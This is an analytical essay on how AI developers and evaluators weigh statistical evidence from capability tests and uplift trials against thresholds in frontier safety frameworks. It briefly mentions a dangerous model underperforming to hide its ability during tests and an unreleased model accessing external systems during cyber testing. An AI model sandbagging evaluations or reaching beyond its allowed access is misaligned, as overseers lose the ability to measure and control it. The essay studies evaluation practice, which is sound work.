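According to Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, safety engineers normally assume that any change to a system or its use invalidates the earlier statistical evidence. A change in use matters as much as a change in the system. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new conditions would be no harder on it.

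Such a strict rule would leave AI evaluators with almost no evidence, because models, tools and attack methods change all the time. The asymmetry between successes and failures allows a more useful rule.

| What has changed | An old success | An old failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, after further training | Usually still counts | Counts at a discount |
| Tools or token budget, now larger | Still counts | Applies only to the old tools and budget |
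| Attack or elicitation methods, now better | Still counts | Applies only to the old methods |
| A new output filter on the same weights | Shows what the model can do, but perhaps not what users can get from it | Still counts if the filter can only block outputs |
| Training data removed, or a smaller model under the same name | Needs a retest | May count almost in full, if nothing else improved |
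| A flaw found in the scoring | Needs a check for false successes | Needs a check for missed successes |

Evaluators can apply such a rule only if they recorded the version, tools, budget, prompts and scoring method. The third row is the easiest to overlook because neither the model nor the product has to change. Someone may publish a new way around a model's refusals months after the test, and the old failures are then weak evidence of what an attacker can now do.

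An evaluator can also work out in advance when old results will stop supporting a claim. Suppose the claim is that the rate is below 10 percent, 60 clean trials put one version's upper bound at 4.8 percent, and the evaluator assumes that the rate at most doubles with each version. The 60 clean trials count as 30 for the next version, which gives a bound of 9.2 percent, and as 15 for the version after that, which gives a bound of 17 percent. To support the claim for that second new version, the evaluator would need to add 13 clean trials.

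The first new version still needs some runs of its own, because the doubling assumption may be wrong. If the success rate had jumped to 50 percent, five runs would have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one success. The evaluator should also report the bound from the new trials alone, so readers can see how much of the claim depends on the discount.

### Trials with human participants

Results from human trials are often out of date by the time they are published. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much an AI model helps by comparing people who have access to it with people who don't. Recruiting and training the participants takes time, and the experiment may last months.

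*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

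The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Their five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that carries a fluorescent marker. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The 95 percent range for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

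Other measures gave some signs of a benefit:

- **Cell culture.** With AI models, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without (*p* = 0.059). They also finished about six days sooner.
- **Partial progress.** The group with AI models had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. The same people attempted many of these steps, so they are not 22 independent results.
- **All tasks combined.** A Bayesian analysis that the researchers added after seeing the low completion rates estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

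The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two fifths of the people with AI models never uploaded an image to one.

The trial was too small for the success rates that Hong and colleagues observed. They had planned for rates of 18.8 percent without AI models and 40.4 percent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI help doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the trial would have needed about 320 people per group, four times as many as it had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

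The trial's age is a separate weakness that more participants would not have fixed. It mostly tested models that were available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants got GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The results appeared in February 2026, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. Novices are also getting more practice with AI models than the four hours of training that the trial provided. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from leading models.

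Like an old failure, the lack of a clear effect on the main measure is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model. The signs of faster progress are more like an old success. If they were real, newer models probably help at least as much, provided they still answer the questions.

Tests on a computer don't need a laboratory, but they can still be slow. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people without a science background complete written and multiple-choice biology tasks over two months. It also had 47 people with a science background attempt longer programming tasks, typically one each. Such tests can't show whether someone could do the laboratory work by hand.

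Results from an old uplift trial's control group, which worked without AI models, go out of date slowly. They show what novices can do with the internet alone, and a new model release doesn't change that. Medical researchers often reuse earlier control groups for the same reason. Suppose a new trial can recruit 150 people and counts the 76 earlier controls at a weight of 0.5, or 38 people. It could then give AI models to 94 people and recruit only 56 new controls, for a comparison about as precise as an ordinary trial of 188. The new trial would have to use the same tasks, scoring and kind of participant. It would also need some controls of its own, because the internet is filling with AI-written answers that participants can find even when the models are blocked.

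## What a threshold decision can rest on

Someone has to choose which values of a confidence bound or likelihood ratio are good enough to release a model, and which should lead a company to add safeguards or stop training. Developers explain how they will make these choices in frontier safety frameworks, public documents that name dangerous capabilities and describe the planned response. The Frontier Model Forum lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and reports that capability tests play a similar role in each.

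### What the frameworks specify

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, gives no number of trials, confidence level or numerical safety margin. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It says that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

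The threshold for automated AI research is the closest to being numerical. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in any earlier period of at least three model generations without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase. If compute and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain. The policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be that the rate has doubled.

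Earlier versions of the policy set a numerical margin. The 2023 version required tests to leave a buffer of sixfold scaling between the tested model and the level of concern. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the right buffer. Anthropic (2026) also lists lapses under the old rules: tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In 2025, Anthropic still required a model without the stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it did not specify the distance.

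Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with every release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. Small improvements can therefore add up until they trigger a new analysis.

If the time horizon for hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, and the fitted curve has a slope of 1, a model line that succeeds at a fixed task 3 percent of the time would reach 10 percent in six months. To claim that the rate will stay below 10 percent until the next report six months later, an evaluator would have to show that it is below 3 percent now. That takes 99 trials without a success, instead of the 29 needed to show that it is currently below 10 percent.

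The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse.

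The Frontier Model Forum describes a staged approach that could reduce the number of trials needed. Developers can first compare a new model with older ones on benchmarks that take few resources to run, then run more demanding tests only if the model comes close to an area of concern. But if this first comparison wrongly makes a model look safe, developers won't run the tests that would have corrected the mistake.

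The standards companies choose can also influence regulation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Deriving the standard from costs

Kaur shows how to calculate the evidence a release needs from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1/*L*. Those odds equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, so a clean result justifies release only if

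likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × prior odds)

Suppose a regulator considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm and starts with even odds between two harm rates. The regulator should then release the model only if the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.01 or less. At 0.01, there is still about a 1 percent chance that the model has the higher rate, so the expected losses from releasing and withholding it are roughly equal. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials when the regulator is distinguishing a harm rate of 1 percent from half that rate. It takes 9,204 when the higher rate is 0.1 percent and about 92,000 when it is 0.01 percent.

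The table shows how many clean trials the rule requires for other choices of *L* and the prior, when the two rates are 1 and 0.5 percent.

| Probability of danger before the test | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 2 | 460 |
| 10% | 21 | 478 | 936 |
| 50% | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 90% | 894 | 1,351 | 1,808 |

Multiplying *L* by ten adds about 457 trials whenever the rule already calls for a test. Even if a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, 2,743 clean trials would be enough at even odds. Dividing both harm rates by ten multiplies the number of trials by ten. The number of trials needed may therefore depend less on how bad people think a disaster would be than on which harm rate they think matters.

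The prior can make the test almost irrelevant. If *L* is 100, a developer who starts with a 1 percent probability of danger needs two clean trials, and one who starts with a slightly lower probability needs none.

#### Who sets *L* and the prior

A developer gains from an early release, while other people would bear most of the harm from a miss, so the developer has a reason to choose a low *L* and a low prior even if everyone involved is honest. Kaur's template for reporting a clean result includes both numbers. Kaur also wants developers to register their decision criteria before deciding on deployment. Independent evaluators would then judge whether the test was large and varied enough to support the claim.

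Registration stops a developer from adjusting the numbers to fit the result, but the original numbers may still be unreasonable. A regulator could set *L* for each type of harm and require developers to report the decision under several priors, as in the table. If a release passes only with a 1 percent prior, the developer should have to justify that prior with other evidence.

Kaur's rule covers only two actions, releasing a model and delaying it. A company can also release it to vetted customers, add filters or run more trials. These options often make a false alarm less harmful, which raises *L* and therefore the amount of evidence needed for a full release.

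The rule also can't make up for a test that a dangerous model could pass by underperforming. With *L* at 100 and even odds, no number of clean trials is enough if there is more than a 1 percent chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability throughout the test. Kaur adds that a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on harm in real use without some assumption about how the test prompts relate to real use.

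Even a published count can measure the wrong thing. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95 percent range for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The published count therefore can't provide the share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate that matters for users.

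### One programme, three versions

Suppose a company tests three successive versions of a model on one hacking task. It uses Wald's sequential test to decide whether each version's success rate is 1 percent or 10 percent, and it starts each version's score at zero. The test stops when the results are at least 19 times as likely under one rate as under the other.

| Version | Successes | Likelihood ratio, 10% against 1% | Verdict |
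|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 31 trials | 0.052 | Ruled out |
| B | 1 in 31 trials | 0.57 | Unresolved |
| C | 2 in the first 12 completed trials | 39 | Ruled in |

Version A passes the test, but that doesn't settle whether the company should release it. If danger and safety were equally likely before the test, the result is strong enough to justify release only if a miss is at most about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad (*L* = 100), the company would need 49 clean trials, unless it had good reason to put the initial probability of danger at 16 percent or less.

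**Version B** needs 26 more clean trials. At the median cost and length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, these would cost about $4,400 and take 17 days if run one after another. Counting version A's failures at half weight would reduce the number to ten, but this assumes that the new version hadn't improved much. B's one success, if genuine, already proves that it can do the task.

**Version C** triggers the threshold because its results fit a success rate of 10 percent much better than a rate of 1 percent. Two successes in 12 trials don't show that its rate is above 10 percent, since the ordinary 95 percent lower bound is only 3 percent. The company should read both successful transcripts, because if one success was false, C would be unresolved too. Lost runs matter less, because the verdict would stay the same even if up to seven runs had crashed and the company counted them all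 as failures.

#### What it costs to treat "unresolved" as "crossed"

A cautious company might stop every test at 31 trials and treat any version it hasn't cleared as dangerous. It would then wrongly flag a harmless version with a 1 percent success rate 27 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent if it continued each test until it reached a verdict. The chance of missing a version with a 10 percent success rate would fall only from 5.0 to 3.8 percent.

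The next table compares the total harm from errors across 100 versions, half of them dangerous, when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. It leaves out the effort of running the trials. The last rule keeps testing but clears a version only when the results favour the harmless rate by 100 to one.

| Rule | False alarms among harmless versions | Misses among dangerous versions | Total cost, in false alarms |
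|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 31 trials and treat unresolved as crossed | 27% | 3.8% | about 200 |
| Continue to a verdict at 19 to one | 2.3% | 5.0% | about 250 |
| Continue, but clear only at 100 to one | 2.4% | 0.9% | about 50 |

Treating unresolved versions as dangerous beats the ordinary test here because a miss does so much harm. If only a tenth of versions were dangerous, the ordinary test would do better, with a total of about 50 against 60. The stricter clearance rule does much better than both in either case, but it takes an average of about 62 trials for a harmless version instead of 40, which would add about $3,700 at Zero Energy prices.

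The company can also treat version B as dangerous temporarily and apply the stronger safeguards while the extra trials run. If B turns out to be harmless, the company has lost a few weeks, whereas a permanent verdict after 31 trials might have meant losing the product.

### OpenAI acts on an unresolved result

OpenAI began treating uncertainty as a reason for precautions before it reached the "Critical" level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. It had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June, and ChatGPT Agent, released in July, did reach "High".

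On August 7, 2026, OpenAI warned about the next level, "Critical." *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and several days of internal tests, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

By August 18, OpenAI had tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The unresolved test was not the only reason for these measures, because an unreleased model had also accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Still, pausing a company's largest training run is far more expensive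 than running a few dozen extra trials.

AISI's December results on Zero Energy supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had by then given both Astra models. Waiting for those results would have delayed precautions by almost four months. But one correct warning doesn't show how often the policy would raise a false alarm. Estimating that rate would require a record of every model that OpenAI could not clear, including those that later proved less capable than it feared.

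### Anthropic declares a threshold met

Anthropic's decision concerned the speed of a whole research programme, so repeated runs of one model could provide only part of the evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report on this risk relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

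Anthropic updated its assessment several times over the next few months:

- **August.** In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI. It did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).
- **Early November.** Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
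- **November 9.** The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.
- **November 10.** Anthropic announced in another filing that it had met the threshold, based on the overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" instead of on observations of current ones.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible, because one describes a single model and the other describes where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows both.

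METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because this range extends well below and above 2, it can't show whether progress has doubled. METR's baseline also may not be the one that Anthropic's policy requires.

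More runs of each model would narrow that range very little, because the estimate depends on the slope of a line through successive models, and the number of models affects that slope more than the number of runs does. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. An outsider with only the public models would have found a smaller increase.

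METR also reconsidered the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) went further and concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

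Readers can't fully check any of these judgements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The threshold was changing too. The February version of the policy described compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it specified that constant or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms. An evaluator comparing the February and November conclusions has to allow for these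 changes as well as new evidence.

#### What meeting the threshold changed

A company can more easily declare a threshold met when doing so doesn't force it to stop. The 2023 policy could have forced Anthropic to pause. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold for automated research makes a model "highly capable", and any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model must undergo external review. Anthropic has to delay development only in certain cases, for example if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors.

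Under the cost rule, *L* is larger when a false alarm does less harm, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence. The same change also makes the declaration less useful as protection. A threshold that mainly triggers reports and reviews can have a low standard of proof, but one meant to prevent a disaster needs a stronger response.

### Testing as a lower bound

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a mathematical reason to act before a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. They place tests on a single scale of danger and assume that a model always fails tests above its true level but may pass or fail tests at or below it. The highest level a model demonstrates is therefore a lower bound on how dangerous it is.

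How far the bound falls short depends on the tests' sensitivity, *r*, the rate at which they detect danger along the scale. If *r* is constant and the model's true level is a distance *d* above a threshold, the probability that the tests show the crossing is

1 − e^(−*rd*)

Suppose one unit of danger corresponds to one month of AI progress and *r* is 0.5. The probability of detecting that a model has crossed the threshold is zero at the moment it crosses, 63 percent when the model is two months past the threshold, and 95 percent when it is six months past. On average, the tests underestimate the true level by 1/*r*, or two months.

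The same formula gives a safety margin. If the company acts when tests show a level *m* below the threshold, the probability that it has reason to act by the time models cross the threshold is 1 − e^(−*rm*). A 95 percent chance requires a margin of about 3/*r*, or six months of progress in this example. If the tests become half as sensitive, the margin must double to a year.

*r* is zero beyond the hardest test in a suite, so models can become too capable for the suite to measure, as some did with AISI's longest hacking tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) finds that the capabilities relevant to automated research are also getting harder to measure. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that models don't surpass the whole suite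 as they improve.

The model can't be used to estimate the downside of a margin, because it assumes that tests never overstate danger. In practice, scorers record false successes and evaluators choose setups that scored well by luck. Danger also has more than one dimension, since an AI system can be good at hacking and poor at laboratory work. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying the accuracy of real tests will usually be difficult, so a company that calculates a six-month margin this way relies partly on a guess about *r*.

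### Acting on forecasts or waiting for measurements

The case for forecasts is strongest when safeguards take a long time to build. Anthropic's plans for automated research include ambitious security projects and comprehensive logging of its AI development. If a company starts such work only after a test proves the danger, it will be exposed until the work is finished. METR's review, published in November, found that models from July may already have crossed the early-warning threshold, so measurements can arrive months late even with unusually good access to internal data.

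A company that releases a model after a clean result is predicting that better prompts, larger budgets and further training won't make the model dangerous before anyone checks again. Critics can object that such forecasts need a reliable theory of progress, which nobody has, and Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer for this reason. But a company still has to make the prediction without a stated buffer, and writing down a rough margin at least lets other people question it.

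A harder objection is that forecasts give the company too much discretion. The word "expect" allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met before its current models had shown it, but another company could use the same word to explain away alarming results. Outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check an expectation, especially when most of the evidence is confidential. Staff and regulators could also stop taking warnings seriously if false ones are frequent.

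Requiring measured evidence limits this discretion, but the effect depends on who has to provide it. If safeguards apply only after someone proves that a model is dangerous, a company benefits from running few trials, and Version B would escape the safeguards because its result was unresolved. If the company instead has to prove that a model is not dangerous before removing safeguards, running few trials works against the company.

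A fair rule would let a forecast add safeguards but require measurements to remove them. A prediction that the next model will be dangerous would be enough to start security work, restrict access or schedule more trials, but the model would still be tested even if it was predicted to be harmless. This matches the asymmetry between successes and failures in repeated trials.

Such a policy will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, so the company should be able to lift them once it has enough evidence. It should also publish each forecast with a date, a probability and the result that would count against it. Anthropic could do this for its November decision by stating what rate of progress it expects from its next models and how sure it is. Its schedule requires another Risk Report by February 2027, where it could compare that forecast with the observed rate.
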